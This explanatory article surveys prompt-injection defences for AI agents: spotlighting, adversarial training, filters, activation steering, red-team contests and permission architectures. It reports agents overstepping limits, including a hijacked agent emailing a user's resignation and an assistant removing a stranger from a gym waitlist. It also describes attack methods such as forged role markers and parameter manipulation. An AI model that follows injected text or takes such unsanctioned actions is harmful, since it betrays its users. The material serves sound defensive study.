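Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on three OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier. With no defence, attacks on a summarising task succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo more than half the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiting halved the success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

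Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 performed well with encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiting, since an attacker who learns the marker can include it in the injected text. With datamarking, a developer can choose a character that never occurs in normal text and delete it from incoming text.

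All 1,000 test documents contained variations on one simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. The test therefore doesn't measure how well Spotlighting works against an attack that reads like an ordinary business email. Spotlighting may also work for a different reason than the one Hines and colleagues give, which is that the marking continuously signals where the text came from. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that its own version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attack text, which made the model less likely to react to them. A defence that depends on how words split into tokens would probably be weaker in some languages than in others.

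### Training the model

Spotlighting leaves the model as it is. Training changes the model so that it gives some text more authority than other text.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges, so a stranger's text has as much power as the developer's. It proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The first version had three levels of privilege and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts. A successor, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), has five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when the overridden instruction comes from a higher level.

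This kind of training makes correct labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged roles will also trust an attacker's text if the surrounding software gives it the wrong role. Attackers can also put forged role markers in an email or a tool result, and a successful forgery helps them more the better the model has learned to respect the markers.

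*StruQ* (2024) describes a defence against forged markers. A program in front of the model puts the request and the data into separate, labelled parts and deletes any reserved markers from the data. The developers also train the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps this structure but changes the training. Each example has one answer that does what the user asked and one that follows the injection, and the model learns to prefer the first. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), this reduced the success of hand-written attacks to nearly zero, as StruQ had done. SecAlign improved more on StruQ against computer-optimised attacks, which succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against undefended models. These attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ.

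Both projects reported little or no loss of usefulness. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested the released models and found some loss, although the models did about as well as an undefended model on the kind of comparison the developers had used.

### Screening what comes in

A company that can't retrain its model can put a filter in front of it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages, and Microsoft keeps updating it. It only flags suspected injections, so the application has to block the text or respond in some other way.

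The main cost is false alarms, because malicious documents are so rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million documents:

- 100 are malicious. The filter catches 99 and misses one.
- 999,900 are harmless. The filter flags 9,999 of them.

The share of alerts that are real is

P(malicious | alert) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

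If Priya receives 50 emails a day, the filter flags a harmless one every other day, while a real attack arrives about every 200 days. She would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. If the software silently blocks whatever the filter flags, the assistant will sometimes miss a delivery date because the filter mistook a supplier's "please confirm by return" for an injected instruction. For half the alerts to be real, the filter would have to flag only about one in 10,000 harmless emails.

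Lowering the false alarm rate usually means missing more attacks. The 99% figure is also an average over known attacks, so it is weak evidence that the filter would catch an email written to get past it. For example, EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier.

### Reading and altering the model's activations

Filters like Prompt Shields examine only the text, but some newer defences examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing each token.

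TaskTracker records a model's activations before and after the model processes outside text, then applies a simple classifier to the difference. A suspicious change suggests that the text has given the model a new task. The method requires access to the activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide. But the check can run on a different model from the one it protects, so a company could use a small open model.

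TaskTracker only detects an injection. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, describes a way to change the activations so that the model is less likely to follow one. The method has four main steps:

1. Collect pairs of conversations that match except for whether the model follows an instruction embedded in a tool result.
2. Average the activations for each side and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction d, which should represent something like "treat this as an instruction".
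3. Check that the direction has a causal effect. Subtracting it should make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it should make the model follow more. Russinovich rejected most candidate directions during screening and testing.
4. In use, subtract the direction from every token of every tool result.

If h is a token's activation, the software replaces it with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

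Here σ is how much activations typically vary along d, and α is the dose. The division and the factor ‖h‖ restore the activation to its original length, so the edit changes only its direction. The software treats all tool results alike, so an attacker has no detector to evade.

Russinovich tested CounterSteer on five open models. On AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces from the previous section, it reduced the attack success rate from between 10% and 49% to between 0.6% and 7.9%. The models still completed 93% to 100% as many ordinary tasks. He also compared it with other defences on one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b:

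| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (delimiting) | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard filter | 1.1% | 58.2% |

The two strictest filters stopped more attacks than CounterSteer but cut the agent's usefulness by about half. Spotlighting did badly, though the comparison used the mode that Hines and colleagues advise against. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, designed CounterSteer and ran the comparison, so someone else should confirm the ranking.

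He also used an automated attacker that rewrote its texts against the defended agent. It succeeded 67% of the time without CounterSteer and 17.5% with it. The main weakness was what he calls parameter manipulation, in which the agent uses the right tool but with a value the attacker supplied, such as a false account number. A search through 24 wordings found one that worked in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 3 of 18 when the attacker wanted the agent to use a different tool.

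In these cases Russinovich could detect the model's decision only as the model wrote out the value, after the steering had been applied. Steering at that point didn't help either. A version of the model trained with SecAlign resisted the attacks much better, with one failure in 18, though its training had included similar wordings. The attacks that succeeded resemble the false data that Choi and colleagues used, which a model can accept without following an instruction.

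### A contest to break an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that Microsoft and its partners ran because developers rarely try as hard to break their own defence as an outsider would. The target was an email assistant much like Priya's, running on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. A participant wrote an email, a simulated user asked the assistant a question, and the participant won if the assistant sent a particular message to an outside address. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

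Participants knew how the defences worked, and after each attempt they learned how far it had got. They couldn't see the assistant's answer or the exact names of its tools. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts in two phases, including 370,724 in the first.

Fewer than 1% of the first-phase attempts fully succeeded. Evading the filters made the attacks weaker. The assistant called its mail tool in about 19% of the attempts that a filter flagged, but in only 4% of those that no filter flagged.

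The table compares the defences. The second column gives the share of teams that eventually beat GPT-4o-mini at the hardest level. For the other two columns, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each filter on all the emails that had made the assistant call its mail tool. The judge is a language model instructed to look for injections.

| Defence | Teams that got through | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 |
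|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | | |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All together | 16.6% | | |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks, but almost a third of the teams beat it because they kept trying. Teams that beat it had failed about 500 times first on average, compared with 89 times for Prompt Shields. The extra attempts help the defender, because someone who has to send Priya 500 strange emails is likely to attract attention. But the judge requires a second model to read every email.

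None of the filters flagged a harmless email in the later comparison, but the test was easy because the organisers had made up the harmless emails and used 300 of them to set the filters' thresholds. Even with no false alarms in 300 emails, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%, the rate that produced 9,999 false alerts in the example above.

GPT-4o-mini, which was trained with an instruction hierarchy, was harder to attack than Phi-3. It did best with two emails in its context and worse with ten, but an assistant working with a real inbox will often have ten or more.

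In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. The organisers had improved several defences at once and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so it is unclear which change helped. The phase was also shorter and attracted fewer teams. Still, this is the best result for layered defences in any of these tests, and the attackers knew what the layers were.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the attacks, without the filters, on models that hadn't been in the contest. The attacks made GPT-4o call the mail tool 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47%, Meta SecAlign (a later version of SecAlign) 32%, and GPT-5 22.8%. On the usual agent benchmarks, GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 0.2% or lower. Contestants had written their attacks to look like everyday office mail, whereas the benchmarks use stock phrases that don't resemble it.

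Russinovich tested CounterSteer on some of the same material by replaying 2,018 successful contest emails against gpt-oss-20b. None worked with the defence on, but only about 6% worked with it off, because the emails had been tailored to other models.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere gave the attacker more help. They tested twelve published defences, ten of them against prompt injection. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated a batch of texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to write the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand.

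| Defence | Type | Result before | Attack success rate in the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | | 71% |
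| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The tenth, Data Sentinel, checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret word. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time. Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like ordinary company policy. A filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate mail.

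These rates are compatible with the contest result, in which fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, because the two were measured differently. The contest figure includes every failed draft. Nasr and colleagues measured the share of targets they could break by the end of a long search, which is closer to the contest's share of successful teams.

They also gave the attacker large amounts of computing power. When attacking a filter, the attacker could see the filter's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing Priya could not. Testing against such a strong attacker is the right way to find out whether a defence can be broken, because nobody should rely on attackers lacking resources, but it doesn't tell Priya's company how often a defence will fail in practice. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful as part of a larger defence, since filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

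On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, as a group, succeeded in every scenario. A developer who tests only with automated tools will miss attacks that people can find.

### Why varied attacks matter more than many attacks

A natural response is to collect successful attacks and train the model on them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection makes a safer model. They used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith (the source of the 7,132 working attacks mentioned in the previous section). They then retrained two small models on each tool's attacks, using two training methods.

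The first method, supervised fine-tuning, has the model copy the actions it took when nobody was attacking. The second, reinforcement learning, lets the model act for itself and gives it a reward:

r = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. Each is 0 otherwise. The agent earns the reward only when U is 1 and A is 0.

He and colleagues tested the retrained models on 40 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, using three kinds of attack that weren't used in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

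| Model | Training method | Smaller set of attacks | Larger set of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (4,282 or 7,132 attacks) | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (1,671 or 1,783 attacks) | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four setups, the model trained on more attacks was easier to hijack, but the evidence is thin. With 40 pairs, the differences in the last three rows are one, one and two pairs. The 20-point gap in the first row is eight pairs, which still falls slightly short of statistical significance in a standard test that treats the two results as independent. The two training sets for Llama-3.1-8B were also nearly the same size. These results are good reason to doubt that training on more attacks always helps, but they can't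 show that it does harm.

He and colleagues suspect that the larger sets lacked variety. An automated attacker is rewarded for success, so it has little incentive to try other tricks once one works. Both tools check for variety, but rewording the same trick could pass those checks. If a tool produces 7,000 versions of an email claiming that the user's task is already finished, a model trained on them may learn to reject that claim but still follow the instructions in an email that presents the attacker's task as a required first step.

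To test this explanation, they had a language model sort the attacks by strategy and measured how well each collection's strategies accounted for a separate set of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's also stopped improving early. PIPETTE, which rewards the attacker for strategies it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60. According to He and colleagues, at most 10% of the adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against models trained with their full method. But PIPETTE also changed how the models were trained, so the variety of attacks may not fully explain this result.

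Google has drawn a similar conclusion. According to *AutoPI* (2026), its automated testing of Gemini 4 rewards finding new manipulation techniques more than finding new wordings.

Retraining also made the models less useful. Without any attack, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of the user tasks before retraining, 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning, and only 15% to 16% after supervised fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the model learns to stop whenever it sees something that looks like an instruction. The reward formula does little to discourage this, since an agent that gives up scores zero, just like one that obeys the attacker.

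### Can the problem be solved inside the model?

Neither side claims that today's models are immune to injected instructions. Optimists think training can make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate, while pessimists think some attacks will keep succeeding and developers will have to design systems to account for them.

*SecAlign*'s early results suggested that language models secure against injection might be possible, but the 96% success rate of attacks against Meta SecAlign has since weakened that case. A stronger case for optimism is that developers have advantages over attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains to hijack its browser agent. This attacker can try each text on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one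 case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that work, then repeats the process.

If OpenAI keeps finding attacks before criminals do, each round should make the remaining ones harder and more expensive to find. Nasr and colleagues give some support for this, reporting that in image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when developers generated new attacks during it, though it protected only against the kinds of attack they generated. The falling success rates against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra also fit the optimists' view. An imperfect defence can still be worth having, just as banks stay in business despite some fraud.

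David C of the NCSC has pointed out that current models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The argument that some injection attacks will keep working starts from this point. On this view, each improvement addresses the attacks developers have thought of and leaves an unlimited number of others.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that whether an agent should send information depends on the circumstances, such as who is asking and why. An attacker can invent circumstances that would make the request proper. If the defender tightens the rules to prevent this, the agent will start refusing honest requests. This argument would apply even to a model that could separate instructions from data.

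For example, Priya may well want her assistant to send the price list to a business partner who asks for it. An attacker who has broken into the partner's mailbox can write the same email. Training can't help the model tell the two emails apart, because their text is identical. A careful human assistant would have the same problem and might phone the partner to check.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that some attacks must get through if the agent is to stay useful, not how many. Most companies would consider the problem solved if the only attacks left would also fool a careful employee. Current models are well short of that, since many of the attacks above would not fool a person who saw the whole email.

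OpenAI partly agrees with both sides. In the same December 2025 post, it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people, but said it expected its training to keep reducing the real risk. Its results for GPT-6 Astra fit both claims, since attacks worked much less often than before but some still succeeded.

OpenAI and David C therefore disagree more about how to handle the remaining risk than about the facts. OpenAI offers a browser agent to the public, keeps retraining it, and advises users to limit which accounts it can reach. David C advises companies to ask first whether they could tolerate a successful attack and, if they couldn't, to consider that a language model may be unsuitable. Whether Priya's company could tolerate one depends mostly on what the assistant could do once a stranger controlled it.

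## What should an AI agent be permitted to do?

A stranger who takes control of Priya's assistant can do only what its permissions allow. Her company sets these permissions in advance and can enforce them in ordinary code, which works the same way however persuasive the stranger's email is. Models are poor at limiting their own actions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, and found that injected text made agents misuse their tools in an average of 90.55% of cases when the agents chose one step at a time, and 79.05% when they wrote a plan first. The attacks were carefully crafted, so an ordinary malicious email would probably succeed less often.

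### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. One of those files held the company's billing records. A customer learned that file's name and told the compiler to put his debugging information there. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

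Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The company let it write in SYSX, the customer let it write to his own files, and it had no way to specify which right it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file would have protected only that file, and SYSX held other sensitive ones. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would have had to hand over a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from conventional access control.

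A hijacked agent is also a confused deputy. When Priya's assistant mails the price list to a stranger, the file server and the mail server correctly allow it because she has permission to read the list and send mail, but neither server checks whether she wanted the list sent.

Capabilities are a weaker remedy for the assistant than for the Tymshare compiler, because the assistant's model receives everyone's text in one context, whereas the compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own instructions. If the assistant holds a capability for the price list, injected text can cause the model to use it. The company therefore has to give the assistant that capability only for tasks that need it.

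### Whose rights the agent uses

Suppose Priya can read 40,000 files at her company, and the 200 employees who use its AI assistant can read 900,000 between them. The company could give the assistant access to these files in three ways.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked assistant can reach | Who appears to be acting |
|---|---|---|
| It uses Priya's own login or token | All 40,000 of her files, and her right to send mail | Priya |
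| It uses one service account for all staff | Up to 900,000 files, whoever made the request | The service account, with no sign of which employee it was serving |
| It has its own identity, and Priya delegates rights to it | Only what she delegated | The assistant, on Priya's behalf |

Letting the agent use Priya's login is simple and gives her no access she didn't already have. But anyone who hijacks the agent gets all of her access, and the logs attribute the hijacker's actions to her.

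When an assistant opens files through a shared service account, the file server no longer checks what each user may see, so the assistant's own software has to do it. If the software gets this wrong, a trainee can ask for the payroll file and receive it. Instructions injected through an email in one person's inbox could also make the assistant access everybody's files.

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one application access to another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth's designers assumed a person would be present to give consent and that access would pass only once, from the user to one application. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad, permanent key. In both cases, the company can no longer tell who was responsible for an action.

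The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own cryptographic keys. Their advice appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. In one scenario from the guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

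Besides giving the assistant a separate identity, Priya's company has to limit what that identity can do for each person and each task. If the company gave the new identity access to all 900,000 files, it would in effect have recreated the service account.

### Combining the user's, the agent's and the task's rights

A sensible rule is that the assistant should have only the rights that the user, the agent and the task have in common:

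R_effective = R_user ∩ R_agent ∩ R_task

R_user is what Priya may do, R_agent is what the company lets this assistant do for anyone, and R_task is what the current request requires. The symbol ∩ means the overlap. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to check a delivery date and send the supplier the warehouse address:

| Limits applied | Files the assistant can read |
|---|---|
| Priya's rights | 40,000 |
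| Also the assistant's, which cover only the purchasing and logistics folders | 6,000 |
| Also the task's, which cover only this supplier's deliveries | 12 |

The price list is in the purchasing folder, so only the task limit protects it.

The same rule applies to mail. Priya may write to anyone, the assistant may write only to saved contacts, and this task requires only the supplier's address. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can still receive what the assistant sends there, but the most he can get from the company's files is 12 documents about deliveries, most of which the supplier probably has already.

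An agent's permissions should depend partly on the user's rights because employees can misuse agents too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. If its rights had depended on the insider's, it would have refused to clean up the logs.

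The company's software has to finalize R_task before the assistant reads any outside text. Otherwise the attacker could use an email to add the price list to the task. Some risk remains even then, because Priya may have pasted a stranger's text into her request.

### Files that too many people can open

R_user can easily be larger than anyone intended. A colleague might share a folder with the whole company because that is quicker than listing names, and a year later it contains salary reviews. Suppose 300 of the 40,000 files Priya can read were overshared like this. She could always open them, but only if she knew where to look. If an assistant searches everything she can read, she only has to ask what her colleagues earn, and it can answer without any attack or failed permission check.

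A stranger who hijacks the assistant can search just as easily, telling it to look for salaries without knowing whether such a file exists. The task limit blocks that search because salary reviews have nothing to do with a delivery, but it doesn't block Priya's, because salaries are what she asked about. Her company has to correct the sharing settings, and it should keep sensitive folders out of the assistant's search until it does.

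An agent can reveal sensitive information by combining files, even when the permissions on each file are set correctly. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined answer. For example, Priya may be allowed to see each order her company places, but a summary of all the orders could reveal a product the company hasn't announced.

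### Ways to narrow access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs a particular tool, what the agent may pass to it, how much of the result reaches the model, and what any helper agent receives. Most existing controls work mainly at the first level.

When Priya connects the assistant to her mail through OAuth, a consent screen asks whether it may read her messages and send mail for her. Each of these permissions is called a scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that a scope covers a type of action, such as sending mail, while her task requires a particular action, such as sending the warehouse address to one supplier. The scope that lets the assistant send the address also lets it send the price list to anyone.

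Short-lived tokens limit how long a permission lasts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is finished and, for high-impact actions, are issued only when the agent needs them. This is a good defence against theft, since an expired token found in a configuration file can't be used. It does much less against injection, because the assistant can read a malicious email and send the price list before its token expires. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a control that limited only the lifetime and number of calls. The control admitted eight calls before the allowance ran out, because it couldn't distinguish the attacker's calls from the user's.

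Read-only access is a good default for an assistant that mostly answers questions. It removes the most obvious way to leak stolen data, though an image or a link in the assistant's answer can still leak it. The developer can add permission to send or change things for the tasks that need it.

A sandbox with a network allowlist limits which addresses the agent's software can contact. The allowlist needs careful upkeep, because EchoLeak got past one by going through an approved Microsoft service that forwarded requests to other sites. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend an allowlist of tools and versions, with regular checks that they are still secure. Such a check could have caught the invoice tool whose description changed after the finance department approved it.

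### Rules on what the agent may pass to a tool

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, checks the arguments of each tool call, such as the recipient of an email. For Priya's delivery question, it would work like this:

1. Before the assistant reads any email, a language model turns Priya's request into rules. One might allow the assistant to read mail only from the supplier's address. The software blocks any call that no rule allows.
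2. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the rules. If it blocks a call, it tells the assistant why, so that the assistant can continue with the rest of the task.
3. After each tool result, the language model proposes an update to the rules, for example to allow a search of the delivery folder.
4. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked.

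If C(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

An update to the rules can take effect without approval only if the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow. An injected email may corrupt the rules that the model writes, but it can't expand the assistant's permissions unless someone approves the change.

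On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate against an agent built on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the attacks that still succeeded mostly used tools that looked very similar to the legitimate ones. In both tests, the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval. Progent also helped models that already resisted injection, such as Claude Sonnet 4, for which the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

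*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent covers only tool calls, so injected text can still distort the answer Priya reads. The guarantee also depends on correct rules, and an update based on a malicious tool result may loosen them. The solver detects a loosened rule, but this helps only if the person asked to approve it refuses.

AgentCap is stricter, and developers write its rules by hand. Its rules for a bank require an agent to look up the balance before sending money. The agent then gets a signed permission that lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, so the agent can't pay an account number found only in a stranger's document.

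| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once, with GPT-5.4's reasoning switched off. They wrote the rules after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, but didn't change them in response to the results. In a real office, people writing rules wouldn't know future requests in advance, so the rules would probably fit less well. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o needed only a text answer, or used arguments and data fields that the rules didn't cover.

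AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each refused call. The score starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second refusal and all its other permissions after the third. This makes it hard for an attacker to keep probing for gaps in the rules, but the attacker might be able to shut down Priya's assistant by provoking three refusals.

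### What MCP's authorization rules cover

If Priya's assistant reaches the company's files through an MCP server, it can use the authorization rules in the MCP standard, which follow a draft of OAuth 2.1, the next version of OAuth. The assistant obtains a token, and the server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server, so a token for the mail server shouldn't give access to the file server.

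*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that this standardises only the login and broad scopes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao identify four things that MCP leaves to each developer: the purpose of a call, where its arguments came from, the steps that must come before the call, and the combinations of permissions that no agent should hold at once. A server could follow the standard exactly and still hand over the price list, because the assistant would present a valid token with permission to read files.

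The rules also don't cover the content a server sends to the model. A poisoned tool description can come from a server that the company has approved and that checks every token correctly.

Passing work from one agent to another creates a further gap. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth's designers never meant it to handle long chains of delegation efficiently. AgentCap requires each new permission to be no broader than the one it came from. If an agent passes on a permission for action a on resource r, with b calls left, expiry time e, and d further handovers allowed, the new permission must satisfy

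a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

For example, an agent that may search the delivery folder five times in the next minute can't give a helper six searches or two minutes. The last condition ensures that the chain eventually ends.

Agents that work together need different permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) studied a team of four coding agents in which one agent runs the tests and another repairs the code. If they share a single set of rules for the task, the rules must allow writing to files so that the second agent can make repairs. An injection that reaches the agent running the tests can then make it write to a file too. Giving each agent its own rules can prevent this.

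### When a person has to approve

An agent can be permitted to take an action only if a person approves it each time. Requiring approval helps most when the action is rare and serious, and when the person can see what will happen and has some way to judge it. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that approval steps often failed when its red team tested them.

One of its remedies is to scale approval to how easily someone could reverse the action and how much damage it could do. For Priya's assistant, that might look like this:

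| Action | Can Priya undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Yes | None |
| Move a delivery in a shared calendar | Yes | None, but she gets a notice |
| Send the warehouse address to the supplier's saved address | No | Her request is enough |
| Send a company file to a new address | No | She confirms the file and the address |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not once a payment has gone out | A colleague in accounts phones the supplier first |

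Requests for approval would then be rare enough that Priya might read them. Microsoft also advises developers to split a combined action into its parts before requesting approval, and to monitor how often the agent makes these requests, since a burst of them may be an attempt to wear the user down.

Developers should base the approval message on the actual tool call, because a hijacked agent can describe its action misleadingly. "Send the supplier the document they asked for" sounds harmless, but Priya would be more likely to object if the message showed that the assistant was about to send the price list to an address she has never used. Showing the real call helps less when the dangerous detail is plausible. If an attacker has supplied a false bank account number, Priya will see it in the message and have no reason to doubt it.

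The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators should decide when an agent needs approval, rather than the agent itself. They recommend requiring approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before the agent deletes important records or sends data out of the network.

Agents can take irreversible actions even when no attacker is involved. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that reserved gym classes earlier than the booking system's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't put the customer back.

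### Official advice and standards

The Five Eyes guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Priya's assistant would probably not meet this standard, because it can read contracts and send mail outside the company.

For agents that a company deploys, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking identity and permission at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval that the system granted at start-up and never reviewed. They also recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. The guidance includes no measurements of how well these controls work or what they cost, so its recommendations rest on the agencies' experience and long-established security practice.

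Booth and colleagues propose a NIST project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents, and they invite comments on what it should cover. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to link its identity to that of the person who approved the action, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They are considering standards including OAuth and SPIFFE, a system that gives running programs their own cryptographic identities.

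The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk scheduled for November. The project is still in planning. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a wider initiative on agent standards on 17 February, which includes research on how agents authenticate themselves. Companies that install agents now will therefore have to choose their own arrangements until a common standard exists.

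### Do tight permissions make agents useless?

People use agents because agents can work out what a job requires, and every restriction risks blocking something the job turns out to need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence for this concern. Noyan wrote 600 office tasks for an imaginary company with 15 types of permission, weighting the more dangerous types more heavily. Limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%.

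But the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% includes permissions that it removed by mistake. If Priya gave her assistant 20 tasks a day, about four would fail or require her to grant another permission. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and rarely grant unnecessary ones. None of the versions he tested met both conditions.

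*PRISM* (2026), which assigns each task to a role with a small set of tools, reports a similar trade-off. It limited a hijacked agent to 15.9% of the damage possible with full access, while agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. Some of the failed tasks might have failed with full access too.

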